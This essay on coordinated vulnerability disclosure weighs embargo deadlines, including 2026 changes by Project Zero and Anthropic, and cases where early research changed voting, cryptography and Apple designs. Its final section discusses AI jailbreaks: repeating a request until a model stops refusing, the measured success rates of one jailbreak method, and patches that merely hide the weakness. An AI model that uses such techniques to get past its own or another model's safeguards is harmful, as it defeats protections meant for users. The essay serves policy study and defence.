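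This is evidence against publishing working exploits early, and weaker evidence against publishing a description. Even Schneier had thought it irresponsible to publish exploits that were easy to use. Kenna's researchers acknowledged that public code helps antivirus companies write detection rules, so some of the head start may consist of attacks that would otherwise have gone unseen. They also studied only vulnerabilities that somebody exploited, so they could not count those that developers fixed in time because of publication.

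### Sell first, fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) explains why the ability to patch also affects what developers release. Providing a patch costs about the same however many customers need it, because sending out another copy costs almost nothing. A $200,000 patch costs $20 a customer for a product with 10,000 customers, and two cents a customer for one with 10 million. By contrast, recalling 10 million cars at $100 each would cost a car maker a billion dollars.

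Delaying a release costs a software company more when its market is larger, because the delay postpones more sales. A company with a large market therefore has a reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and fix them afterwards. Customers may not object, since they get to use the product sooner. But releasing early and patching later is worse for customers who never install the patches, and it doesn't work for flaws that no patch can remove.

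If researchers keep a vulnerability private until the developer finds it convenient to patch, the developer has little to lose by releasing a buggy product. Under a strict embargo deadline, a late repair does more harm to the developer, which might persuade it to test more before release. This is plausible, but Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could find no good data showing that embarrassment leads companies to produce more secure software, and he knew of anecdotes to the contrary.

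### Would anyone else have found it?

Rescorla had a more basic doubt, which was whether researchers should look for vulnerabilities at all. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find one. If she reports it, the developer issues a patch, attackers learn from the announcement, and they attack everyone who is slow to install it. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she says nothing, one possibility is that nobody ever finds the vulnerability and nobody suffers. The other, with probability p, is that attackers find it. They then exploit it privately for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until defenders notice and the public phase follows anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the expected cost only if

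p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p must be above 80%. Rescorla expected private attacks to do less damage, since only a few people know about the flaw and one of their victims will eventually notice.

He then argued that p was probably small. If a program contains a vast number of vulnerabilities and people find them in random order, two people will seldom find the same one. His data included the vulnerabilities in four operating systems, and he could not rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were practically endless. In that case, finding and patching vulnerabilities hardly improves the product.

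Ozment replied that the database was unsuitable for this purpose. Its dates could be wrong by months, it left out many vulnerabilities, and it did not record how many people were looking for them. He traced the vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2 to the dates they entered the code. Two statistical models fitted his data, and both suggested that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking. He called this inconclusive. In 2006, his larger study with Stuart Schechter also found a decline, but it began later and was slower than he had thought.

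Ozment's other finding is more relevant to embargoes. Using Microsoft's patch announcements and researchers' reports, he concluded that people often found the same vulnerability independently within a fairly short time of each other. His method was rough, but p was clearly not negligible.

Later estimates did not settle the matter. According to Flashpoint, a security company, the research organisation RAND put the chance of two parties finding the same vulnerability at about 5.7% a year and suggested that the protection gained from disclosure may be modest. In the worked example, this would make h about 0.00016 and the best day for a patch near day 136, so a 90-day limit would be too short. *Taking Stock*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center (2017), said there was still little academic work on rediscovery, even though governments needed it to decide which vulnerabilities to keep for themselves.

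Rescorla's argument depends on researchers finding vulnerabilities in a random order. He recognised that if everyone found them in the same order, someone else would soon find any vulnerability that a researcher kept secret. He thought this unlikely because different researchers examine different parts of a program. The assumption is much less safe when they all give the same code to similar AI models.

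### The deadlines of 2026

By spring 2026, open-source maintainers were receiving a flood of vulnerability reports that researchers had produced with AI. Stanley (2026), who coordinates such reports, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days but that their processes were "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything an AI model had found, and to stop using embargoes for such reports. Coopersmith (2026), in a reply under the same title, thought that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet name servers agreed with him.

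Project Zero's change followed in November. Since 2021 the team had given developers 90 days to produce a patch, plus 30 days for customers to install it before the details came out. Under the new rule, it publishes the details a fixed number of days after the report, whether or not there is a patch. The wait is 90 days for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

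Silvanovich's reasons correspond closely to the terms of the embargo model. Language models help attackers find vulnerabilities and make it more likely that several parties will find the same one, which raises h. They also help attackers work out an exploit from a patch. She considers zero days a reasonable, if imperfect, estimate of how long this takes, whereas the average in the honeypot study was 16 days. If she is right, withholding the details for 30 days after a patch does little for customers beyond giving them a false sense of secrecy. The worked example omits losses from attacks that follow a patch, so it understates the harm to people who install patches slowly. An earlier deadline helps them only if the developer also delivers the patch faster or protects them in the meantime.

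Developers told Project Zero that cutting its deadline immediately would give attackers unpatched vulnerabilities. They also warned that programmers might neglect worse vulnerabilities from other sources to meet the team's deadline, and that some companies would stop trying if they knew they could not meet it. The last warning corresponds to the floor in the worked example, below which a deadline makes the vulnerability public without speeding up the patch.

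Project Zero's answer is a gradual timetable, which relies on developers getting faster. If the example's other numbers stay the same, a developer will meet a 30-day deadline only once patching costs have fallen from 400/τ to 225/τ or less. Silvanovich hopes developers will use the time to improve their processes, but the team has set the 2028 date without knowing whether they will.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set out a faster cut. The AI company uses its own models to find vulnerabilities in other people's software. For those it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity and 45 days for others, instead of 90. If a maintainer does not respond, it will aim to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days rather than 30. It will still allow only seven days for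 a vulnerability that attackers are using.

Anthropic explains that the old limits were based on the assumptions that people repaired software at human speed and that two parties seldom found the same vulnerability. It now sees more rediscovery, and AI models can help write patches. In the model's terms, h has risen and C has fallen. Both changes make the best patch day earlier, but only the fall in C lowers the floor. Anthropic also tries to lower C by including a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending them many findings.

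The two organisations disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because severity affects how much harm a vulnerability does but not how likely attackers are to find it. In the model she is right about h, but the amount of harm matters too. If customers lose 2 units a day instead of 1, the developer's floor falls from 40 days to 28, because its quarter of the loss is larger. A 30-day deadline then works for the severe vulnerability but not the milder one, which is a reason for two limits like Anthropic's. Project Zero's defence is practical. It reports only vulnerabilities of substantial severity and wants a rule simple enough to automate, because it now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year and has no time to negotiate over each one.

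They also differ on what to do after a patch. Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero has dropped its separate waiting period, although a developer who patches on day 10 of 90 still gets 80 days before publication. If attackers can reconstruct everything from the patch, neither delay protects people much. If only skilled attackers can do that, Anthropic's 30 days may still protect people from the rest.

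Both organisations allow for cases where a quick fix is impossible. Anthropic will negotiate the timing of disclosure for vulnerabilities that affect critical infrastructure or require a change to a technical standard. Project Zero has made rare exceptions, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in the design of computer processors.

Neither organisation gave a figure for rediscovery, so the value of 0.02 in the worked example is only an illustration, and outsiders cannot check whether the real increase justifies 30 days rather than 45 or 60. There is at least one prominent case of rediscovery. In autumn 2026, developers patched two serious vulnerabilities in PHP, the language behind many websites. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the security firm Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and that another firm, Wiz, had independently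 found both.

### Who needs the time

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the PHP vulnerabilities, which had taken two months to deal with. It proposed a five-stage plan, led by the maintainers, for vulnerabilities that affect many products at once. First, the maintainers and researchers confirm the problem and test a patch, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. Selected organisations then get advance notice so that a hosting company, for example, can prepare a temporary defence. Governments get notice next, and then a wider group of distributors and operators. Once the patch is out, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps install it.

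OpenAI would choose who hears about a flaw early based on their role in protecting others, how long they need to prepare and whether they can keep a secret. Maintainers would make the final decision. The plan does not set the embargo's length, and OpenAI asked maintainers and researchers for advice on it.

In the embargo model, this plan mainly reduces losses after the patch, because distributors and hosting companies can act the day it appears. But each organisation told early could also leak the details, which has the same effect as a higher h. The plan therefore suits a vulnerability that reaches customers through a long chain of suppliers better than one that a single developer can repair on its own servers. OpenAI recognised the danger, and its plan includes reconsidering the timetable if details leak, if attackers start using the vulnerability or if a public patch reveals it.

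Embargoes are sometimes broken. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) described how his employer, the security company Semgrep, had prepared defences for its customers under an embargo when other companies published about six hours early, before the patch was out. Space Rogue, a former member of the L0pht, the group behind the Windows password-cracking program, blamed those companies' marketing departments. When word of a vulnerability gets out early, Red Hat, which distributes and supports Linux, considers the embargo over and publishes at once so that its customers know about the risk.

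Someone can also break an embargo without being told about the flaw. Open-source maintainers often work in public, so a small code change may be the only clue. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such clues into working exploits. He concludes that projects must patch and release faster. For these projects, T may be the day a programmer first submits the fix, whatever date the parties have agreed.

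Red Hat objects to this hurry because finding a vulnerability is only the first step. Writing for the company in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argued that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish. Experts must still check that a report is genuine, judge its real effect, produce a reliable patch and advise the people who run the software, who need clear information and time to protect their users.

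Red Hat has a commercial interest in this point because it sells this kind of work, but the point bears on the model's most doubtful input, the cost of a patch (C). Anthropic expects AI to make patches cheaper. C may fall a long way if most of that cost is in writing the code. But if most of it is in checking reports and testing patches on old versions of the software, a flood of reports could make each patch more expensive, because the same few people must handle them all. That would raise the floor while deadlines were getting shorter.

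Volunteer maintainers are in the worst position. Open Source Security (2026), a site about the field, points out that vulnerabilities cost companies money because they have contracts and customers. A volunteer may bear almost none of the users' losses. If λ in the worked example were one sixteenth instead of a quarter, the floor would be 80 days, and a 30-day deadline would leave users exposed for 50 days. This calculation assumes that only money motivates maintainers, which is unfair to people who work for free, but many of them also lack the time to respond.

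The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have responded by giving up secrecy for most of their reports. In October 2026 they asked people to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on the project's public bug list and to report only the more serious ones privately. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) urged other projects to do something similar, because they receive more reports than they can handle and this would reduce some of the load.

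In the model this sets T at zero, by far the worst choice in the worked example. But the model leaves out the work of keeping a secret, such as running a private discussion and arranging a common release date. When the possible damage is small, that work can outweigh the benefit of secrecy, and it takes time away from the dangerous cases. The main risk for curl is that the person reporting a vulnerability must judge its severity before the maintainers have seen it, and cannot take the report back if the judgement was wrong.

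## When has research published before deployment changed a design?

Embargoes are for systems that already have users. A design is easier to change before deployment, but developers do not always change it. Several cases from voting, cryptography and consumer technology, and later from warnings about prompt injection in AI, show how developers have responded to early findings.

A case supports early publication if the finding was published before people relied on the system and somebody changed or dropped the design because of it. The date is usually easy to establish, but it is harder to show that the finding caused the change.

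### The Pentagon's voting experiment

In 2004 the US Department of Defense planned to let soldiers and other Americans overseas vote over the internet. Its Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment, or SERVE, would handle up to 100,000 votes from 50 counties in seven states during that year's primaries and general election. The department aimed to eventually serve about six million people.

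The department had asked ten computer security experts to review the system. Four of them published their own report on 20 January. *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004) recommended shutting the project down at once. The four argued from the design alone, without attacking the system. Voters would use their own Windows computers, where a virus could change a vote before the software encrypted it. The server would then receive a valid ballot for the wrong candidate, with no paper record to check it against. Attackers could also set up fake voting sites, flood the real one with traffic or buy votes automatically.

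The four researchers praised SERVE's engineers and wrote that no other team could have done better. The weaknesses lay in the internet and the personal computer, so no change to SERVE could remove them. The researchers also objected to running it as an experiment. A well-hidden attack would leave no sign, so people would take an election with no detected attack as proof of security and expand the system.

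CBS News' *Pentagon Votes 'No' On E-Balloting* reported that the Pentagon at first said it was confident enough to proceed. But on 30 January Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz signed a memo ending SERVE's part in the election. The Los Angeles Times' *Web Voting Program Scrapped* put the programme's cost at $22 million and quoted the memo's reason, an "inability to assure legitimacy of votes". The critics had made the same argument, and the memo came only ten days after their report, so the report very probably caused the decision.

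SERVE's defenders also had a case. Route Fifty's *Some security analysts cast a 'no' vote on Defense's online absentee voting* (2004) reported that they described the four as a minority of a panel that had knowingly included strong critics of internet voting. They wanted small, controlled experiments, which can reveal crashes and confusing screens but cannot settle a dispute about attacks that nobody would notice. Cancellation also disadvantaged the voters concerned. They could still vote by post or fax, as Garamone noted in *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans* (2004), but a faxed ballot offers little secrecy.

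The report stopped one system, which nobody redesigned. It also advised against attempting anything similar until the internet and home computers were rebuilt on safer foundations. Election officials largely disregarded this advice. By 2010, 19 US states used some form of internet voting and at least 12 more were reportedly considering it.

### A public trial in Washington

Washington, D.C. planned to offer online voting to its overseas residents that November. Its elections board first published the source code and invited anyone to attack a mock election. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took part with three colleagues, though the board gave only three days' notice. He wrote in Princeton CITP's *Hacking the D.C. Internet Voting Pilot* that he and others had long urged officials to hold open tests like this.

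*Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) reports that the team read the code for a few hours and found a mistake in how the server encrypted uploaded ballots. The server pasted part of each ballot's file name into a command inside double quotation marks, which, unlike single ones, do not stop Linux from running instructions within them. The team uploaded a ballot with a command in its name, and the server ran the command.

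Within 48 hours of the system going live, the team had almost complete control. They replaced every vote already cast and made the server replace later ones as well. The software had left unencrypted copies of the secret ballots in a temporary folder, which let the team work out how nearly everyone had voted. The same folder held a 937-page file with the login details that voters were to use in the real election. The board had already sent those details by post and had no time to send new ones.

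The team also made the "Thank You" page play the University of Michigan's fight song. Officials learned of the intrusion about 36 hours later, after someone on a mailing list asked what song the system played after a successful vote. The team could also watch the staff through two server-room webcams that had no password.

The board ended the test and changed the design by removing the more dangerous function, the online return of ballots. Overseas voters could still download a blank ballot, but they had to print it and mail it back.

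The board could instead have corrected the quotation marks and gone ahead. Wolchok and colleagues argued against this because a web application has many places where a similar mistake could occur, and a single mistake is enough to let an attacker in. The slow detection of this intrusion supports their argument, since it gave officials little reason to expect that they would notice the next one.

The outcome also depended on luck. The server's logs showed only a few weak attempts by other testers, which Wolchok and colleagues attributed partly to the short notice and partly to the lack of a clear safe harbour. If the Michigan team had been busy that week, the board might have taken the lack of reported break-ins as a sign that the system was secure. The test was also due to end only three days before real voting began, which would have left officials too little time to assess a less dramatic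 finding.

### Swiss Post's source code

In 2017, the Swiss government decided that suppliers of the most ambitious voting systems had to publish their source code before the systems could be used. Swiss Post, the national postal company, wanted approval for a system that could serve every voter in a canton. It published the code on 7 February 2019 and invited the public to attack the system for four weeks from 25 February.

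On 12 March, 33 days after the code appeared, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) announced a serious vulnerability in the shuffling of votes. Before electronic ballots are counted, several servers shuffle them so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server must then prove mathematically that it has not replaced any votes.

The proof uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: the server fixes a number without showing it and cannot change it later. For a single number a, the commitment is

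C = H^r × G^a

H and G are public numbers in a suitable mathematical group, and r is a random number that the server keeps secret until it opens the envelope. The method is safe only if nobody knows the exponent e for which G = H^e. A server that knows e can rewrite the commitment as H^(r + ea). It can then claim to have committed to any other number b by revealing

r′ = r + e(a − b)

For example, with e = 5, r = 7 and a = 1, the commitment is H^12. The server can open it honestly as a = 1 with r = 7, or dishonestly as a = 0 with r = 12.

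Swiss Post's software created these public numbers by picking random exponents and raising a known number to them. Anyone who kept the exponents could calculate e, so a dishonest operator could change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. The system's formal proof of security assumed that the shuffle was sound, so it did not rule this out. Swiss Post and its supplier, Scytl, fixed the problem by deriving the numbers with a public method that prevents anyone from knowing e.

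That same day, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) stated that the system did not meet the legal requirements. This mattered because federal authorities could refuse the licence. The Chancellery added that the older system, which four cantons were already using, was unaffected. But on 29 March it reported another vulnerability that did affect the older system, in the mechanism voters use to check that the server recorded their choice. Swiss Post withdrew from the vote of 19 May. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) called the withdrawal logical and reported no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier votes.

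The public attack on Swiss Post's e-voting system missed the serious problems, which people found by reading the code and documents. IPC's *Swiss Post temporarily suspends its e-voting system* (2019) reproduced the company's statement that nobody had hacked the electronic ballot box, and the Chancellery classed the 16 accepted findings from the test as breaches of best practice that posed no major risk. An early test can therefore miss a fundamental failure if it gives outsiders the wrong thing to attack.

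In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues later described several more ways to fake the system's proofs. They also found that one weakness had been present in the version Swiss cantons had used since 2016, and another in a system that New South Wales in Australia used for a state election. Publishing the failures of an unreleased design therefore also revealed weaknesses in related systems already in use. They thought publishing was far better than leaving those elections open to undetected manipulation, and they had agreed the timing with the Swiss authorities.

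An embargo would have done little to keep the shuffling problem secret. Two other researchers, Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni, had found it independently. Swiss Post's terms for access to the code forbade publication for 45 days after the last message about a vulnerability, but the code was circulating freely, and Lewis and colleagues had used an unofficial copy.

Swiss Post then rebuilt the system, which neither American project had done. Esseiva, Høgåsen and Monnat (2023) list improvements made to voter authentication, input checking and the mathematical proofs after an independent examination. Swiss Post has published the new code since 2021 and pays people who find vulnerabilities in it. The Swiss Federal Council gave three cantons permission to use the system (*Federal Council approves resumption of online voting trials*), and 4,239 people voted with it on 18 June 2023.

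Six cantons now run e-voting trials, still limited to part of the electorate, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting*. Another public hacking test in July 2026 drew more than twice as many participants as the year before, and none broke into the ballot box, according to Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions one high-risk issue. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reported in November that five of the cantons want to expand their trials. The 2019 test should make them cautious about relying on a clean result, although outsiders have at least read the system they use.

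### Contests that reward attackers

Cryptographers routinely attack designs before they are deployed. In December 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, invited designs for encryption and digital signatures that would withstand attacks by a future quantum computer. It accepted 69 entries for the first round and spent the next several years eliminating candidates.

The contest attracted attacks partly because entrants had to publish full specifications and working code, so an attacker needed nobody's permission. Breaking a well-known entry also earns a cryptographer a good paper and perhaps a better job. Entrants had a further reason to break one another's designs, since they were competing. During the second round, Jintai Ding, a designer of the signature scheme Rainbow, and his colleagues broke LUOV, a rival scheme that the Belgian cryptographer Ward Beullens had helped design. Rainbow went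 on to reach the final.

*Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, February 2022) attacked Rainbow, then one of NIST's three remaining finalists for signatures. To check a Rainbow signature, a computer substitutes it into a public set of quadratic equations. Finding a solution is easy only for someone who knows the equations' hidden structure, which serves as the secret key. Beullens found a much faster way to recover that structure. Against the smallest version in the second-round submission, his attack took 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop. Rainbow's designers could have enlarged the equations, but that would have lengthened public keys that were already more than a hundred kilobytes long. In July NIST chose the other two finalists and a third scheme from its list of alternates.

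That month NIST also kept a scheme called SIKE for further study. About four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven released *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), which broke the method underlying SIKE. Two parties using this method each publish a mathematical curve and the positions of a few extra points, which they need to compute the same secret. Castryck and Decru used those points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret. Their program broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core, and they later cut this to about ten minutes. SIKE's designers accepted that the scheme was insecure, and it left the contest.

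NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 without either scheme, and nobody had to replace the schemes in bank cards or web browsers. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on live web connections in 2019, but only alongside an established method that still protected the traffic. Collingridge recommended easily reversed choices like this one.

NIST's contest succeeded partly because it was slow. Cryptographers had known Rainbow since 2005 and SIKE's underlying method since 2011. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that the extra points could break altered versions of the method, but the full attack came five years later. If NIST had wanted a standard by 2020, it might have chosen a scheme that was later broken on a laptop. Openly inviting attacks makes it more likely that researchers find flaws early, but doesn't guarantee that they find the difficult ones in time.

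### Wi-Fi and the web

Two widely used protocols, or sets of rules for communication between computers, allow a rough comparison of security analysis done after deployment and before it. WEP was the encryption in the first Wi-Fi standard, published in 1997. The committee that wrote it got little review from outside cryptographers, who examined it closely only when Wi-Fi was already on sale and spreading.

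In *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed that WEP reused its keystream, the random-looking data that scrambles each message. WEP varied the keystream by adding a 24-bit number to the key, but a busy access point would use all 16.8 million or so possible numbers in about five hours. Two messages scrambled with the same keystream help an eavesdropper read both. Later that year, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a way to recover the key itself, and a team that included Avi Rubin soon made it work in practice. Wagner and Rubin were later among the four critics of SERVE.

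When researchers broke WEP in 2001, a large amount of equipment already used it. The industry's first replacement, in 2003, had to run on that hardware, which limited its design. A full replacement followed in 2004, but shops and households kept their old equipment. In 2005 thieves broke into the network of the American retailer TJX through a store's WEP-protected Wi-Fi, and the company later reported the theft of at least 45.7 million card numbers. The payment card industry's rules allowed shops to use WEP until 30 June 2010.

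Research has changed TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, both before and after deployment. Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe compare the two processes in *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (2016). For TLS 1.2 and earlier versions, engineers released a version, researchers broke part of it, and the engineers patched it. These fixes could create new problems. After an attack in 2011, many websites switched to RC4, the cipher that WEP had used. In 2013, when RC4 protected about half of TLS traffic, Paterson and others published attacks on its use in TLS. The standards body didn't ban it until 2015.

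The TLS 1.3 working group published its drafts and encouraged academics to attack them before the protocol was released. In *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3* (2016), Cas Cremers, van der Merwe and two colleagues modeled the tenth draft in a program that searches for every way an attacker could combine the protocol's messages. The program found no attack on that draft. The researchers then added a feature, planned for the next draft, that would let a server ask for a user's certificate after the connection had begun.

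With that feature, the program found an attack. A user connects to a malicious server, which opens its own connection to the real one. When the real server asks for proof of identity, the malicious server passes on the request, and the user signs it. The signature did not cover enough detail to tie it to one connection, so the real server would accept the attacker as the user. The working group confirmed the problem. Some members had already suggested making the user sign more information, and the attack showed that this was essential. The fix required changing a document, but after release it would have required updating browsers and servers around the world.

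TLS 1.3 became a standard in August 2018. Van der Merwe took part in both the attack and the comparison, so she had reason to favor early analysis, but the record of older TLS versions supports her view. Early analysis still missed an attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published in 2019, in which a computer that shares a key with another is tricked into connecting to itself. The security proofs had left out this case.

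Equipment already in use also constrained the design of TLS 1.3 before the protocol was deployed. Some firewalls and other network equipment blocked connections they did not recognise, so the working group made the opening messages of TLS 1.3 look like those of TLS 1.2.

### Apple's photo scanning

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a database of known child sexual abuse images. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash and compare it with the fingerprints in the database. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could examine the matching photos and report the user. Apple published technical descriptions of the system before its release, which was planned for later that year.

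On 18 August a developer published a version of NeuralHash extracted from existing iPhone software, and within hours a researcher had made two different images with the same fingerprint. An attacker might use such images to get an innocent person flagged. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, and that a second fingerprint check on its servers and a human reviewer would catch false matches. The discovery was embarrassing but did not defeat the design as Apple had described it.

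The more serious objection was that the system could be used for other purposes. The fingerprints in a phone's database do not reveal what images they represent, so a government could demand that Apple add political images. Two Princeton researchers, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, had built a similar system and warned in the *Washington Post* that it could easily be used for censorship. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to include only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. Critics did not think a promise was enough, because better code could not remove the danger.

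This argument was partly technical and partly political, and there was public pressure from the start. Thousands of people signed an open letter, and more than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Apple postponed it on 3 September, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers. The fullest technical critique, *Bugs in Our Pockets* by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues, appeared in October, too late to have caused the delay. Vanessa Teague, who had examined Swiss Post's code, co-wrote it.

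Apple confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. In 2023 it gave reasons similar to the critics', including that scanning would create new ways to steal data and could lead to wider surveillance. Apple may have come to agree with the critics, or it may have cited their reasons to avoid admitting that it feared losing customers. Child-protection campaigners considered the decision a serious mistake because abuse images would remain undetected in iCloud. The case shows that criticism before launch can stop a product, but it is weak evidence that a technical finding alone would have done so.

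### Warnings that changed little

People remember cancelled designs more readily than ignored warnings, so a collection of famous cases exaggerates the influence of early research. For example, Congress required the programme that became SERVE even though experts, including a national commission on elections, were already questioning whether internet voting could be secure. The Pentagon's earlier pilot, in the 2000 election, had cost $6.2 million and delivered 84 votes, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Internet voting project cost Pentagon $73,809 per vote*.

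Two years after cancelling SERVE, the Pentagon introduced another online system to help overseas voters register and vote. The same four researchers who had criticised SERVE warned of the new system's risks, including identity theft, in *Internet Voting Revisited* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2006). They pointed out that the Pentagon's internal review had already raised all of their concerns, but the department had gone ahead anyway.

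The two episodes involved the same critics and the same department, so comparing them helps explain why the outcomes differed. The department had invited the researchers to examine SERVE, and they published in 2004, more than nine months before the general election. In 2006 it released no technical specification and announced the system only in September. The researchers published on 25 October, 13 days before the vote. Officials may also have seen the later system as less risky, so secrecy and haste probably don't fully explain the difference.

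Selection can also hide successful warnings. Few people outside the working group heard about the attack on the TLS 1.3 draft, because a corrected draft harms nobody and gets no news coverage. Developers presumably also make many early repairs after private reports, which outsiders cannot count. When a system is cancelled, we cannot tell whether anyone would have attacked it. We therefore cannot calculate a success rate for early warnings from these cases, but they can suggest when a warning is likely to work.

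### Conditions for early influence

| Case | What outsiders could examine | Who could refuse or change it | Installed base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERVE, 2004 | The design, by invitation | Department of Defense | None | Cancelled |
| Washington, D.C., 2010 | Source code and a test server | Elections board | None | Online return of ballots dropped |
| Swiss Post, 2019 | Source code and documents | Federal authorities | An older version in four cantons | Withdrawn and rebuilt |
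| Rainbow and SIKE, 2022 | Full specifications and code | NIST | Trials at most | Rejected |
| TLS 1.3 draft, 2016 | Every draft | Working group | None for the new version | Draft corrected |
| Apple's photo scanning, 2021 | Technical descriptions and extracted code | Apple | None | Postponed, then dropped |
| Pentagon's second system, 2006 | No published specification | Department of Defense | None | Went ahead |
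| WEP, 2001 | The finished standard | Standards body and manufacturers | Large and growing | Replaced over many years |

A public specification helped in most of the successes because it let people the developer had not chosen look for failures, so the developer could not avoid criticism by picking agreeable reviewers. SERVE shows that private access can be enough to find a problem. But the six reviewers who did not sign that report had the same access, and the pressure on the Pentagon came from the published warning.

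Someone must also have the authority to reject the design and a reason to do so. The Swiss authorities and NIST were well placed to reject a design because neither had built the system it was examining. Rejection meant delay and some embarrassment for them, but not the loss of a product. The Department of Defense was judging its own projects, and it reached opposite decisions in 2004 and 2006. Apple was also judging its own product, and it postponed the launch only after a month of public protest.

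A flawed design is easier to reject when few people use it, as the contrast between TLS 1.3 and WEP suggests. The TLS group also had two decades of mistakes to learn from and far more attention from cryptographers. Still, WEP's critics supplied clear evidence of its flaws in 2001, and the shops that kept using it had no quick way to act on that evidence. The 2006 case shows that a flawed design may not be rejected even when it has no users.

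Having an alternative also helped. NIST had other entries to choose from, the election officials could still use the post, and websites could keep using TLS 1.2 while the working group corrected its draft. A developer that has only one design and has already promised a launch date would probably resist the same finding more, even if nobody depends on the product yet.

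## Does the case for publishing carry over from software to AI?

Coordinated disclosure developed around ordinary software. It assumes that a developer can reproduce a reported failure, write a specific patch and get the patch to users, and that a single developer is responsible for fixing the problem. All four assumptions are less likely to hold for AI models, especially models that anyone can download.

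### Failures that come and go

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same request differently each time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that one refusal does not rule out a harmful answer when someone repeats the request. If a jailbreak works in 5% of attempts, a developer who tries it once will probably see a refusal and close the report. An attacker who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

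The success rate is hard to measure. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge may label the same answer differently from one run to the next. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), an attack that appears to succeed 70% of the time in one paper may score 50% or 85% in a replication with the same attack and model. The paper proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if several independent evaluations all find harm. This would show a developer which prompts reliably produce harmful answers, but it would leave out a jailbreak that works 5% of the time, which an attacker can still use by trying repeatedly.

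Randomness also makes a repair harder to confirm. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 refusals in a row. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot tell which version of a hosted model they are using, and cannot reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the product it was used through and even the user's location.

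Ordinary software can fail intermittently too, but a programmer can usually trace the failure to a mistake in the code. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have no such clear link to its behaviour.

### Patches that leave the weakness in place

Most software patches change only a few lines. To repair a model, a developer can fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) or try to make it unlearn something dangerous. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that both methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the vulnerability better. They think a developer can be certain of removing the vulnerability only by retraining the model from scratch, which costs too much to do after every report. Even a retrained model produces new text each time and may produce something unsafe.

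A developer that runs the model on its own servers can instead add a filter, a separate program that blocks suspicious requests or answers. Every user gets a new filter at once. Publication may prompt such repairs. One method of generating jailbreaks had worked on 44% to 50% of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, depending on the source of the requests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that after researchers released their collection of jailbreaks, the method's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. That test, from June 2024, covered one known method and does not show how well a new one would have worked.

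Other weaknesses have remained despite years of publicity. Researchers have spent over a decade studying how small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds little progress in preventing it. Conventional security also has a few long-lived vulnerabilities that nobody can patch, but they are exceptions.

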